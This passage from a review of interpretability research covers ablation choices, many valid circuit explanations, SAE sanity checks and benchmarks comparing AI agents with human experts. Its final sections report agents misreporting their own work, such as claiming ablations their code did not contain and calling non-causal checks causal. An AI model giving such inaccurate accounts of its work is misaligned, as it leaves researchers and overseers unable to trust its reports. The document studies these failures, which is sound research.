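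Miller and colleagues conclude that the type of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation removes everything, including the information that the next word should be a name. Replacing activations with their averages over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Both methods are valid, but they have different correct answers. The seven earlier circuit studies that Miller and colleagues reviewed all used different procedures, so a published faithfulness of 90% doesn't show that a circuit is better than one with 80%.

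### Several explanations that all pass

Even a perfect score does not show that an explanation is the only one that fits. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to check every possible circuit.

The researchers first worked as an automatic search does, finding circuits and then interpreting them. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly. For each one, they found an average of 536 ways to read its neurons as logic gates consistent with the neurons' activity, giving more than 45,000 explanations of a network with six hidden neurons.

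They then worked in the opposite direction, from a hypothesis, as a researcher would. XOR can be computed in several ways with different intermediate steps, for example as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". They picked two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that could represent each step. To test a match, they swapped activations between inputs and checked whether the output changed as the algorithm predicted. Both algorithms had matches that passed perfectly, 159 in total.

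As the network's hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when they started from algorithms. Keeping only the simplest explanations still left more than one.

XOR may be an unusually bad case because it has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so few tests can rule out a wrong explanation. A language model can be tested on any number of prompts. The number of explanations also fell when a network had to learn up to four logic gates at once. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why. They also found thousands of valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

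An explanation that lets someone reliably predict or control a model is good enough for those purposes, even if a different algorithm would pass the same tests. Finding out which algorithm the model runs requires a test on which the candidates would give different results. Starting from a human hypothesis doesn't solve this problem, because a researcher who tests only one algorithm and sees it pass has no reason to look for another.

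### Searching again with different data

An automatic search has one practical advantage, which is that researchers can repeat it many times and see how much the result changes. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this for EAP and its variants on three familiar tasks in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They drew 100 random resamples of each dataset, ran the search on each one and compared the circuits with the Jaccard index:

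overlap = edges in both circuits / edges in either circuit.

The average overlap was 0.56. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 72% of their edges. The overlap was about 0.8 when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or generated a new dataset of the same kind. Circuits were less stable in the larger Llama models than in GPT-2 Small.

Some of the variation comes from the model itself. In GPT-2 Small, the exact measured effect of each edge typically varied between prompts by about half of its average size. EAP's estimates were noisier, often varying by more than their average size. Whether an edge near the cut-off is included in the circuit can therefore depend on which prompts are sampled.

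Changing the settings of the search had a larger effect. On the later-year task in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one version of EAP-IG found a circuit of 28 edges, which gave a different answer from the full model on 19% of prompts. A version that combined scores differently and used another type of ablation found a circuit of 10 edges, which disagreed with the full model on 20%. Their overlap of 0.086 works out to three shared edges. A researcher who ran only one version would not have known that a very different circuit did about as well.

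The evidence is less clear for the indirect-object task, where the circuits in the same model had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. Disagreement among circuits this unfaithful is unsurprising. Comparing only highly faithful circuits would better test whether the method is unstable.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers report the overlap under resampling and treat 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. Circuits found by hand may be just as unstable as automatically found ones, but their overlap is hard to measure because that would mean repeating months of work with new prompts and preferably new people.

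### Features from networks with random weights

A good feature-finding method should find less in an untrained network than in a trained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the original models and on copies with randomized weights. They then sampled 100 features from each SAE, had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model label them, and scored the labels with fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the right tokens are marked.

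In the largest model, the scores for trained and random versions overlapped. SAE reconstruction scores were often similar too. As a control, the researchers gave each token a new random vector every time it occurred. Labels for the resulting features scored close to chance, which shows that the test can detect completely meaningless features.

The likely reason is that text already has a lot of structure before a network processes it. A random network still turns the word "bank" into similar activity each time it appears, so an SAE can find a "bank" feature and a language model can label it correctly. But the label describes the text, not anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy experiments that random networks preserve or even increase this structure, but they did not settle which effect matters more.

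A different measure did separate the two kinds of network. Heap and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t),

where *p(t)* is the proportion of the feature's activity that falls on token *t*. A feature active only on "bank" has an entropy of 0, while one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as it should if features become more abstract. In random models it stayed low. Heap and colleagues therefore don't claim that SAEs find nothing real in trained models, only that a high average label score is not evidence that they do. The gap between trained and random models was also larger in small models, and earlier work at Anthropic had found that label scores separated the two well in a one-layer model.

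Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, extended this kind of test by randomising the SAE instead of the language model. They fixed parts of the SAE at random values, or let them move only a limited distance from a random start, and trained the rest as usual. On Gemma-2 2B and Llama 3 8B, these restricted SAEs did almost as well as normal ones.

| Measure | Restricted SAEs | Normal SAEs |
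|---|---|---|
| Variation in activity explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automatic label score | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying concepts from single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Editing facts by changing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The editing result is the most surprising, since editing tests whether a feature affects the output. However, some of these SAEs are not entirely random. Under the mildest restriction, each feature's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. A direction at that limit can still have a learned component of 0.6 perpendicular to that starting point, which leaves a lot of freedom in a space with thousands of dimensions.

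Korznikov and colleagues also trained four types of SAE on artificial activity built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, the SAEs explained 71% of the variation, but three of the four types recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. They found the most common features and missed the rare ones, which weakens the hope that searching without a hypothesis will reveal rare behaviour that nobody thought to look for. The failure isn't inevitable, since the best type recovered 99.9% of the features when all were equally common.

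Other methods have similar problems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a brain-scanning study in which standard analyses found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. It notes that even causal analyses can give plausible explanations of random networks, and argues that researchers should test each finding against explicit alternatives. Bolukbasi and colleagues' test with random directions showed that people's interpretations need the same check.

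### What a label predicts

A label for a neuron in a trained network can be wrong in two ways. A neuron labelled "years" might stay inactive on many texts that mention years, or it might also respond to prices. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues treat a label as the claim that a neuron is active on all texts that mention the concept and on no others. They test this claim by measuring precision, the proportion of texts matching the label that activate the neuron, and recall, the proportion of texts activating the neuron that match the label. If 100 texts mention a year and 60 of them activate the neuron, precision is 60%. If the neuron is also active on 140 other texts, recall is 60 / 200 = 30%.

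They then treat the label as a causal claim. If the neuron carries the concept through the model, changing the neuron's activity should change how the model uses that concept. For the "years" neuron, a researcher could replace its activity with its activity on a text about a different year, then check whether the model's answer moves toward that year.

Huang and colleagues used these two tests on GPT-4's labels of GPT-2 XL neurons and found high error rates and weak causal effects. The weak effects may be due more to the neurons than to GPT-4, since changing one neuron has little effect on a concept spread over many. The study didn't test labels written by people, so it doesn't show that people would have done better.

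### Features found with and without a hypothesis

MIB includes a more direct comparison between the two approaches. In its second set of tests, a researcher writes down a hypothesis as a small algorithm with intermediate variables, and each method searches the model for one of those variables. When the model adds two numbers, for example, the variable might be the carried 1. The sum 17 + 25 involves a carry and 30 + 47 does not. If a method has found the carry correctly, patching it from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32.

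Distributed alignment search takes a variable from the hypothesis and trains a direction in the model's activity to represent it. A second method uses an algorithm to select the existing SAE features that fit the variable best. A third makes the same kind of selection from the raw dimensions of the model's activity. The table shows how often the patched model gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers.

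| Variable | Model | Direction trained for the hypothesis | Raw dimensions | SAE features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer letter, easier science questions | Gemma-2 2B | 88% | 82% | 70% |
| Answer letter, easier science questions | Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 85% | 74% |
| Position of the right answer | Gemma-2 2B | 76% | 63% | 54% |
| Position of the right answer | Llama 3.1 8B | 74% | 69% | 55% |
| Carried one in addition | Gemma-2 2B | 31% | 33% | 32% |
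| Carried one in addition | Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 47% | 38% |

On the science questions, the direction trained for the hypothesis did best, and the SAE features did worse than using no SAE. When a researcher already has a good hypothesis, this result supports using it to find a feature. An agent could also supply the hypothesis by writing the same small algorithm.

The poor results for addition show the limits of this approach. The methods may have failed to find the carry, or the models may not add by carrying. Anthropic's attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku had shown a different procedure, in which one path estimates the approximate size of the sum and another computes its last digit. If Gemma and Llama do something similar, a better method for locating the carry won't help, and a person or an automated system will have to propose another algorithm.

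Nobody has run the equivalent experiment for circuits. Shi and colleagues tested manual circuits but no automatic ones, while Mueller and colleagues scored search methods but did not include the manual circuits in the comparison. Their results can't be combined, because the two studies used different measures and faithfulness depends heavily on the procedure. A fair comparison would have people and a search algorithm find circuits for the same new behaviour, fix the type of ablation beforehand and test both circuits on prompts that weren't used to find either one. It would also need to record how long each took, since a search that can run a hundred times in a day may be more useful than a person who takes months to find a slightly better circuit.

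## How AI agents compare with human experts

Three studies from 2026 come closest to comparing AI agents with human experts in interpretability. Haklay and colleagues compared an agent's explanations of circuits with published ones. Khan and colleagues used small models with known programs inside, which gave them more reliable correct answers to check against. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues had agents search for SAE features and compared their choices with features that experts had already selected. None of the studies had people do the agents' tasks under the same conditions, so the results show how close agents come to finished expert work, but not how they would do against an expert with the same tools and time.

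### Explaining six published circuits

Haklay and colleagues gave their agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.1, six circuits from earlier papers. In those papers, researchers had sorted each circuit's components into groups and described what each group does.

| Task | Example | Model | Components | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | "John gave a drink to" → "Mary" | GPT-2 Small | 18 heads | 6 |
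| Indirect object | As above | Pythia-160M | 14 heads | 7 |
| Later year | "from the year 1732 to the year 17" → "33" or later | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads, 4 MLP layers | 2 |
| Acronyms | "Chief Executive Officer", "CE" → "O" | GPT-2 Small | 8 heads | 3 |
| Coloured objects | "What color is the pencil?" → "blue" | GPT-2 Medium | 27 heads | 3 |
| Entity tracking | "Box F contains the" → "apple" | LLaMA-7B | 64 heads | 4 |

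The first circuit has 18 heads instead of the original 26 because it omits the eight backup name movers.

The agent received the list of components, 20 example prompts and the position in the text where each component acts. It studied one component at a time. It could look at where a head attended, patch activations and use the logit lens, which converts a component's output into scores for the next token, skipping the later layers. After the agent had described every component, Claude grouped the components by function.

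GPT-5 then marked the results by matching each description to the published group description that fitted best. A match counted as correct if the component belonged to that group. Haklay and colleagues also measured how well the agent's groups matched the experts' groups.

The agent scored fairly high but rarely matched the experts completely. The one-shot system did about as well with only a fixed set of results, so the agent's 6,382 tool calls brought no consistent improvement.

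This way of marking is lenient. The later-year task, for example, has only two groups, so guessing would be right about half the time. An explanation can also contain a serious mistake and still be closest to the right group. In one run, the agent studied a name mover head and wrote five hypotheses, including that the head works only with verbs of giving. It tried other verbs, swapped the names, added a third person and replaced the people with companies. It concluded that the head finds the person who isn't acting, works only for human names, and carries information about position but not about which name is right. The last conclusion conflicts with the account by Wang and colleagues, in which name movers copy a name, and with the agent's own finding that the head's output strongly favoured the recipient's name.

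Haklay and colleagues consider experiments like these an important advantage over the one-shot system, and point out that their scoring gives no credit for running them. But good experiments should eventually lead to better explanations. To show that they do, someone would have to test both systems' explanations on new prompts.

### A model that already knows the answer

Claude Opus 4.1 had also memorised one of the circuits, the indirect-object circuit. When Haklay and colleagues asked about it without giving the model any experimental results or web access, the model described the types of head and listed their locations in GPT-2 Small. Its answer included all 16 heads in five of the six groups, with two extra heads among the duplicate-token heads. GPT-5, which marked the explanations, had also memorised parts of the circuit.

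This would have been easy to miss, because Claude did not mention during its analysis that it recognised the task. Most of its explanations also avoided the original paper's terms, although the one-shot system did describe one head as a "name mover". Both systems made mistakes on a circuit that Claude could recite, so an imperfect score doesn't prove that a model hasn't seen the answer.

A model can also make a good guess about how a circuit works without remembering the published account. Claude wrote that it did not recognise the entity-tracking circuit, but it described a procedure that broadly agreed with the published one: link each object to its box, carry this information forward, find the right box and copy its object. Researchers have explained only a few circuits in detail, and many work in similar ways, so a model trained on the literature has a good chance of guessing how the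 next one works.

To find out whether Claude was using the experimental results at all, Haklay and colleagues mixed them with noise:

noisy result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result.

At α = 0 the systems received the real results, and at α = 1 they received only shuffled ones. Performance on the indirect-object circuit changed little up to α = 0.7, then fell sharply for both the agent and the one-shot system. If Claude had simply reproduced the paper from memory, shuffling the results would have made little difference even at α = 1.

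The test doesn't rule out that memory helped. Suppose a head puts 80% of its attention on the recipient's name. At α = 0.6, the noisy result still has 32% there, plus 48% on some random word. If the random word changes from prompt to prompt, only the recipient's name keeps appearing. A careful reader could find that pattern without knowing the circuit, but a model that expects a name mover would find it more easily. Haklay and colleagues accept that either careful reading or memory could explain why moderate noise had little effect.

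### Expert labels that may be wrong

Comparing an agent with published work also assumes that the published work is right. One attention head in Pythia-160M had been labeled a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments did not consistently support that label. Haklay and colleagues therefore checked it and found that the head fitted the label in only 42% of cases. An agent that describes this head accurately may lose points for disagreeing with the experts.

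The entity-tracking circuit has a larger problem of this kind. Its discoverers labelled 40 heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the object in the right box and copy it. Haklay and colleagues checked all 40 on 500 prompts, and only 12 attended most to the right object more than half the time. The rate ranged from 90% for the best head to 2% for the worst. Another head attended most to the right object in 17% of cases, while the logit lens ranked a wrong object first in 66%.

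The label may still be reasonable for the group. The prompts contain several objects and many other words, so a head that attends most to the right object a quarter of the time does better than chance. But a label that fits a group only loosely is a poor standard for grading explanations of individual heads.

### Testing groups by swapping weights

Haklay and colleagues also devised a test that doesn't need the experts' answers. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends and another that determines what it writes. The researchers swapped each set separately for every pair of heads, using 40 prompts per task. They measured the change in the model's next-token probabilities with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is zero if nothing changes, and averaged the two results:

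distance between two heads = ½ × (change from swapping where they attend + change from swapping what they write).

They then judged each grouping with a standard measure called the silhouette score. For a single head, it is

s = (b − a) / max(a, b),

where *a* is the head's average distance to the rest of its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.4, for instance, the score is 0.5. The score for a grouping is the average over all heads. It can range from −1 to 1, and a negative score means that heads tend to be closer to another group than to their own.

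| Task | Random groups | Experts | Agent, average | Agent, best run | One-shot, average | One-shot, best run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.08 | 0.21 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
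| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 | −0.09 | −0.08 |

On the swap test, the experts' groupings beat the agent's average in all five tasks, though the difference is tiny for coloured objects. The agent's best run beat the experts in three tasks. Some of that is luck, because there were 15 groupings to choose from, but a researcher could also use the swap test to pick the best of several runs without knowing the right answer. In four tasks, groupings that scored better on the test also tended to agree more with the experts, but in Pythia-160M there was almost no relationship.

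Even the experts scored no higher than 0.21, so either their groups include heads that do somewhat different jobs or the test is too strict. Two heads in different layers could do the same job and still be hard to swap, because the residual stream changes between layers. The test also doesn't measure whether the descriptions are accurate, so a system could group the right heads together and be completely wrong about what they do.

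Automatic grouping did better in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026), which compared it with human grouping on 15 attribution graphs for Gemma-2-2B. A language model described each group of features, and another then had to pick the one feature out of ten that belonged to the group. On this test, the automatic groups were at least as easy to interpret as the human ones. The swap test is harder to pass because the model's behaviour has to stay the same when heads are swapped.

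### Circuits with known programs

Khan and colleagues built AgenticInterpBench from InterpBench, the collection of small models that researchers trained to implement known circuits. This avoided both memorised answers and doubtful expert labels. They left out the indirect-object models and used the source programs to write a correct explanation for each of the 163 components in the remaining 84 circuits.

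The agent HYVE (for "Hypothesize, Validate, Explain") receives a circuit and a few examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It observes a component, hypothesizes what the component does, plans an intervention and writes the code to run it. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HYVE tries another, up to three in total. If none succeeds, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

HYVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, worked well on the first component of the model that computes the proportion of characters so far that are "x". It found that an MLP layer's output was very different for "x" but nearly identical for all the other letters, and proposed that the layer detects "x". It then swapped the layer's outputs for "x" and "c", which changed the model's answer almost as much as swapping the letters themselves would.

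The second component is an attention head that averages this signal over all the positions so far. HYVE correctly said that the head computes the running proportion, but added that it attends mainly to the positions with an "x", when it actually attends equally to every position so far. HYVE received half marks for this explanation.

The table shows HYVE's results with four language models. The role category is one of five types, such as "detects a property of a single input". GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored each explanation 0, 0.5 or 1, and Khan and colleagues kept the lower score.

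| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right role category | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Component explanation, average score | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Right description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The best result for role categories, 79%, is less impressive than it looks because three of the five categories occur only in MLP layers and the other two only in attention heads. A program that always chose the most common category for each type of component would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%, which is barely below Qwen's 67%.

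The task descriptions are also weak evidence of interpretability skill, because an agent can guess the task from the examples. Khan and colleagues ran Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, on 31 of the tasks, using the same Claude model as HYVE but without HYVE's fixed steps. It identified the task as often as HYVE did, about 77% of the time. But it intervened on the model under study in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it never loaded that model.

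The explanation score is therefore the most informative of the three, and the best average on it was 0.59. This is a conservative estimate because it uses the lower of two marks. With Gemini's marks alone, the Claude version would have scored 0.68.

### Where HYVE went wrong

Khan and colleagues examined 17 components in more detail to see where HYVE's failures began. One researcher rated whether each hypothesis followed from HYVE's own observations, on a scale from 0 to 2. The three proprietary models each averaged 1.94, and Qwen averaged 1.41. Two annotators then rated whether the planned experiment would test the hypothesis, and GPT-5.4 scored 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71.

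Claude planned to ablate the attention head in the "x" example and check whether the running proportion became less accurate. This would show that the head matters, but not whether it attends to every position equally or prefers "x", which is what HYVE got wrong.

Good plans often failed because of faulty code. GPT-5.4 had the best plans, but almost half of its attempts to run code ended in an error. Common mistakes included mixing up array dimensions and not accounting for a special marker at the start of each text, which shifts every position by one. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans were weaker. Khan and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is testing hypotheses reliably, since most of the hypotheses were reasonable.

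This conclusion needs some qualification because the ratings measured only whether a hypothesis followed from the observations, not whether it was correct. The two annotators also agreed only moderately on which experiments were sound. The study also compared HYVE with a version that skips testing, which gives more direct evidence. Without testing, the average explanation score fell from 0.58 to 0.51 with Claude, from 0.59 to 0.53 with Gemini and from 0.46 to 0.45 with GPT-5.4. Testing therefore added only a little to the score that HYVE's first guess earned.

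### An arithmetic circuit in Llama 3 8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HYVE on an ordinary language model, Llama 3 8B. Mamidanna and colleagues had earlier found a circuit that this model uses to answer questions such as "A+B+C=". The paper describing that circuit appeared after the reported training cut-off dates of the models HYVE used, so those models were less likely to have memorised it.

Khan and colleagues chose ten components and worked out their roles by hand on 99 sums. Three heads each carry one of the numbers to the end of the prompt, and two more are backups for the third number. One MLP layer also contributes to the calculation. The other four are decoys: their outputs look as if they contain the answer, but removing any one of them has little or no effect. Three people then rated HYVE's explanations.

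| Model running HYVE | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

The best example of HYVE learning from a failed prediction is its work on one of the backup heads. With Claude, it saw that the head mostly attended to the third number and guessed that this was the main route for that number. If so, removing the head should have made the model much less accurate, but it had no effect. HYVE then proposed that the head was a backup. To test this, it first removed the two stronger heads for the third number, and removing the backup as well then made the model perform much worse. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy fell from 41% to 12%. ACDC tends to miss backups of this kind.

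Gemini gave the best explanations on the small models and by far the worst here. It often made the mistake of assuming that a component mattered because the logit lens found the answer in its output. For example, the correct sum was among the logit lens's top five tokens for the last MLP layer in 57% of cases, but removing that layer lowered the model's accuracy only from 100% to 99%.

Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but they show that a good score on small artificial models may not carry over to a real one. Larger tests are probably affordable, since HYVE cost $0.40 to $1.76 per circuit on the main benchmark with the three proprietary models.

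### Finding one feature among 131,072

In Tan and colleagues' benchmark, an agent started with a concept, such as "cat", "Portuguese" or "job postings", and had to find the SAE feature that best represents it in one layer of the model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The 20 tasks covered 17 concepts and two layers, each with 131,072 features. Before submitting one feature, the agent could write its own texts and see which features were most active on them, or measure particular features. Each of the ten agents did every task three times.

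Tan and colleagues scored the submitted feature in three ways. The first score, rank, compares how prominent the feature is among all active features with how prominent the experts' feature is. The second is selectivity:

selectivity = 100 × (2 × AUROC − 1),

where AUROC is the probability that the feature is more active on a text that expresses the concept than on a control text. The controls include deliberately confusing cases, such as English sentences about Portuguese.

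The third score measures steering. The evaluator adds the feature's direction *d* to the model's activity *h* with strength *α*,

h ← h + αd,

and has the model answer 20 ordinary requests, such as "Introduce yourself in two sentences." GPT-4o rates from 0 to 4 how strongly each answer shows the concept. The score is

steering = 100 × (T(feature) − max(T(none), T(random))) / 4,

where *T* is the average rating with the feature, with no steering and with a random direction of the same size. Negative results count as zero. If the average is 3.4 with the feature and 0 for both controls, the score is 85.

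| Features chosen by | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.00 | 98.92 | 57.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.30 | 92.91 | 30.26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.35 | 91.89 | 28.99 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.21 | 90.11 | 31.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.65 | 90.03 | 30.16 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.92 | 83.36 | 20.54 |

The agents came close to the experts on selectivity, where Kimi K3 did best among the agents. On steering, even the best agent, Grok 4.6, scored little more than half as high as the experts. The differences in steering between the top agents are too small to matter, given how much their scores varied between runs.

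Some of the agents' experiments were very good. While looking for a "cat" feature, Claude Opus 5 found one that activated strongly (32.92) on a sentence about a cat on a windowsill. It then tested the feature on phrases that merely contain the letters "cat". The feature reached 44.00 on "Copycat killer" and 24.54 on "Catalytic converter", so it was detecting the letters, not the animal. Opus 5 rejected it and chose the experts' feature, which scored 1.27 and 0 on the same two phrases.

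Opus 5 also made a basic mistake when looking for a feature for Portuguese. It wrote a short passage about going to a bakery and translated it into Spanish and English, a good way to separate the language from the subject. The feature it was considering scored higher on the English version (4.50) than on the Portuguese one (3.81), but Opus 5 submitted it anyway. Steering with this feature produced no Portuguese. GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when looking for a feature for clinical symptoms. Its chosen feature scored 70.25 on a patient history that mentioned no symptoms, and GLM-5.2 dismissed this in its report as negligible.

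Searching more widely did not reliably improve the agents' scores. Opus 5 tested about 80 features per task. Kimi K3 tested only 32, using half as many texts, but scored nearly the same overall.

### How the expert features affect the gap

The experts' scores depend on how Tan and colleagues chose the expert features. The one for "cat" came from Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring features, where it is the standard choice for steering. For the others, the curators used 12 texts to find candidates and another 20 to check them. The selectivity score uses the same 20 texts, which the agents never saw. The experts' selectivity score of 98.92 is therefore partly a result of choosing features that did well on the test, and the six-point gap might shrink on new texts. The experts' rank score is 100 by definition.

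The steering gap is harder to explain this way because it is so large, but some of it could come from how the steering strengths were chosen. Each expert feature had a strength set in advance, while the evaluator chose the strength for each agent feature by trying several values on five prompts and rejecting any that produced broken text.

The experts' features were not always the best for steering either. For real-estate listings, the experts' feature scored 39.4, while Sol and Grok chose one that scored 90.0 and Kimi K3 chose one that scored 94.4. Steering with the agents' features broke 32.5% and 52.5% of the answers, respectively, but the experts' feature was even worse at preserving the original request. For Portuguese, Sol's feature scored 88.75 on steering and the experts' scored 85.00, but Sol got only 3.97 for rank because its feature was much less prominent.

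The most important limitation is that the agents couldn't steer the model. They could measure when a feature was active but not how it affected the output, which was tested only after they had submitted their choice. Tan and colleagues describe the result as a weakness in causal validation, but the agents had no opportunity to do causal validation. The repeated runs give a rough estimate of how much a steering test would help. If Grok could have kept whichever of its three submissions steered best on each task, its average would have risen from 31.47 to 46.00, closing more than half of the gap.

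### Proposing hypotheses or testing them

In *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk for the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that by 2025 getting agents to run experiments was no longer the bottleneck. The code failures in Khan and colleagues' study suggest that this was too optimistic for some models, but it seems about right for Claude Sonnet 4.6, since 93% of its code ran.

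Evidence from all three studies suggests that agents struggle more with testing hypotheses than with proposing them. This is clearest in the feature search, where the records show which features the agents considered and which they chose. Claude Opus 5 found the experts' feature in 57 of its 60 attempts but submitted it in only 25. In another 27, it tested the feature and chose a different one. Some of those decisions may have been sensible, since the experts' choice wasn't always best. But Opus 5's alternatives had little effect on the model's output, and their steering scores averaged about 11 on the 13 tasks where Tan and colleagues compared such choices.

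However, simply adding more tests didn't help much. Haklay and colleagues' agent was no better than the one-shot system, and HYVE lost only a few points when it skipped testing. This is probably both because the agents' tests often couldn't distinguish the right answer from a similar wrong one and because the tasks were easy enough for a first guess to be nearly right. For the backup head in Llama 3 8B, the first guess was wrong but the test was good, and the result led HYVE to the correct explanation.

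These studies can't show that agents are good at proposing hypotheses in general, because people had already done much of that work. Haklay and colleagues and Khan and colleagues told the agents which components mattered, and Tan and colleagues told them which concept to look for. The explanations also came from a small range of familiar roles. No agent had to come up with an idea as unexpected as the Pizza algorithm for modular addition, which Zhong and colleagues proposed after the standard explanation failed. On such a problem, proposing the first hypothesis could again be the hardest part.

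Newer models might also perform differently. None of the three studies tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Better programming ability should reduce the code errors that hurt GPT-5.4's performance in HYVE, but it is less clear that newer models will choose better features. Tan and colleagues found that agents with higher scores on a general intelligence index also tended to do better on their benchmark, but they could compare only four models. With so few, a relationship at least that strong would appear by chance one time in six, and the relationship with steering was even weaker.

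## How errors change when machines do the research

Claude Opus 5 once submitted a feature for Portuguese that was more active on English. A human expert would be unlikely to make that mistake, but people make others. So automation changes both the number and the kinds of errors in interpretability research, and a check that catches one kind can miss another.

| Who does the work | Typical error | Example | A check that can expose it |
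|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Selective examples | Labelling a BERT neuron from its top sentences in one dataset | Sentences from other datasets |
| Person | Attachment to a story | Calling a head a "previous-token head" when this fits 42% of cases | Ordinary text |
| Person | Few checks | Skipping tests of the duplicate-token heads for lack of time | A second team or a program that runs them |
| Search algorithm | Answers fitted to the metric | Dropping the negative name movers because the score improves without them | A different metric |
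| Agent | Reports that don't match the code | Claiming an ablation that the code doesn't contain | Reading and running the code |
| Agent | Misread results | The "Portuguese" feature | Comparing the result with a prediction made beforehand |
| Agent and AI judge | Shared blind spots | Both accept a familiar explanation that is wrong | New data from the model under study |

Researchers have known for years about the errors people make in interpretability research. Leavitt and Morcos warned in 2020 that visual inspection can lead to cherry-picking, intentional or not. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) finds that people in the field have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions.

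Agents can also hold on to an explanation despite evidence against it. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent, running on DeepSeek V4 Pro, that concluded that no model could exceed 85% accuracy on its artificial data, even though an earlier version of that data had produced 100% accuracy. The agent mentioned that its data might be harder than real data, but dismissed the idea for unrelated reasons.

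### Searches that choose the worse circuit

A search algorithm can be no better than its metric. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits of the same size can be identified by its higher faithfulness. They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts, then checked how often each circuit reproduced the full model's answer on 100 new prompts. They called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness did worse on the new prompts.

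The circuits came from running four search methods, including ACDC and EAP-IG, on four tasks that researchers had already studied by hand. The worse circuit had the higher faithfulness score in 13% to 24% of pairs, depending on the method.

Geng and colleagues also made circuits without a search, by swapping parts of published circuits for other components. On the later-year task, ranking by faithfulness put pairs of these circuits in the wrong order 4% of the time when the ablated edges were given values from other prompts, and 53% of the time when they were set to zero (zero ablation). In the pairs misranked under zero ablation, the circuit ranked higher was on average 26 percentage points worse on the new prompts.

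The researchers' explanation is that ablation changes the inputs to the remaining components, so a circuit can score well because it works on unnatural inputs, even if it poorly describes the intact model. When they restored some of the intact model's signals, 96 of 100 selected misrankings reversed.

Some of the misrankings are probably noise. When the edges carried values from other prompts, the average loss in misranked pairs of edited circuits was 1 to 4 points on the four tasks, which is small for a test with 100 prompts. But a search that keeps the best-scoring circuit out of thousands will tend to favor any circuit whose score overstates how well it meets the real goal.

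### Reports that do not match the work

Agents can report experiments they didn't run. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, Chenhao Tan of the University of Chicago described agents that claimed to have run ablation studies, though their code didn't show any. Agents also claimed causal validation when their checks were not causal. On an indirect-object task, an agent's "validation" involved no experiment, only a check of whether a component was on its list of source components. In the blog post *MechEvalAgent* (2025), Bai, Holtzman and Tan say that agents may know words such as "ablation" and "patching" without knowing what the procedures involve.

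The best figures on how often this happens come from other sciences. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied 135 submissions by nine agents on problems in the computational and physical sciences. Only 21 passed an AI judge's integrity check. The judge found mismatches between paper and code in 52% of the relevant checks, but hard-coded results in only 1%.

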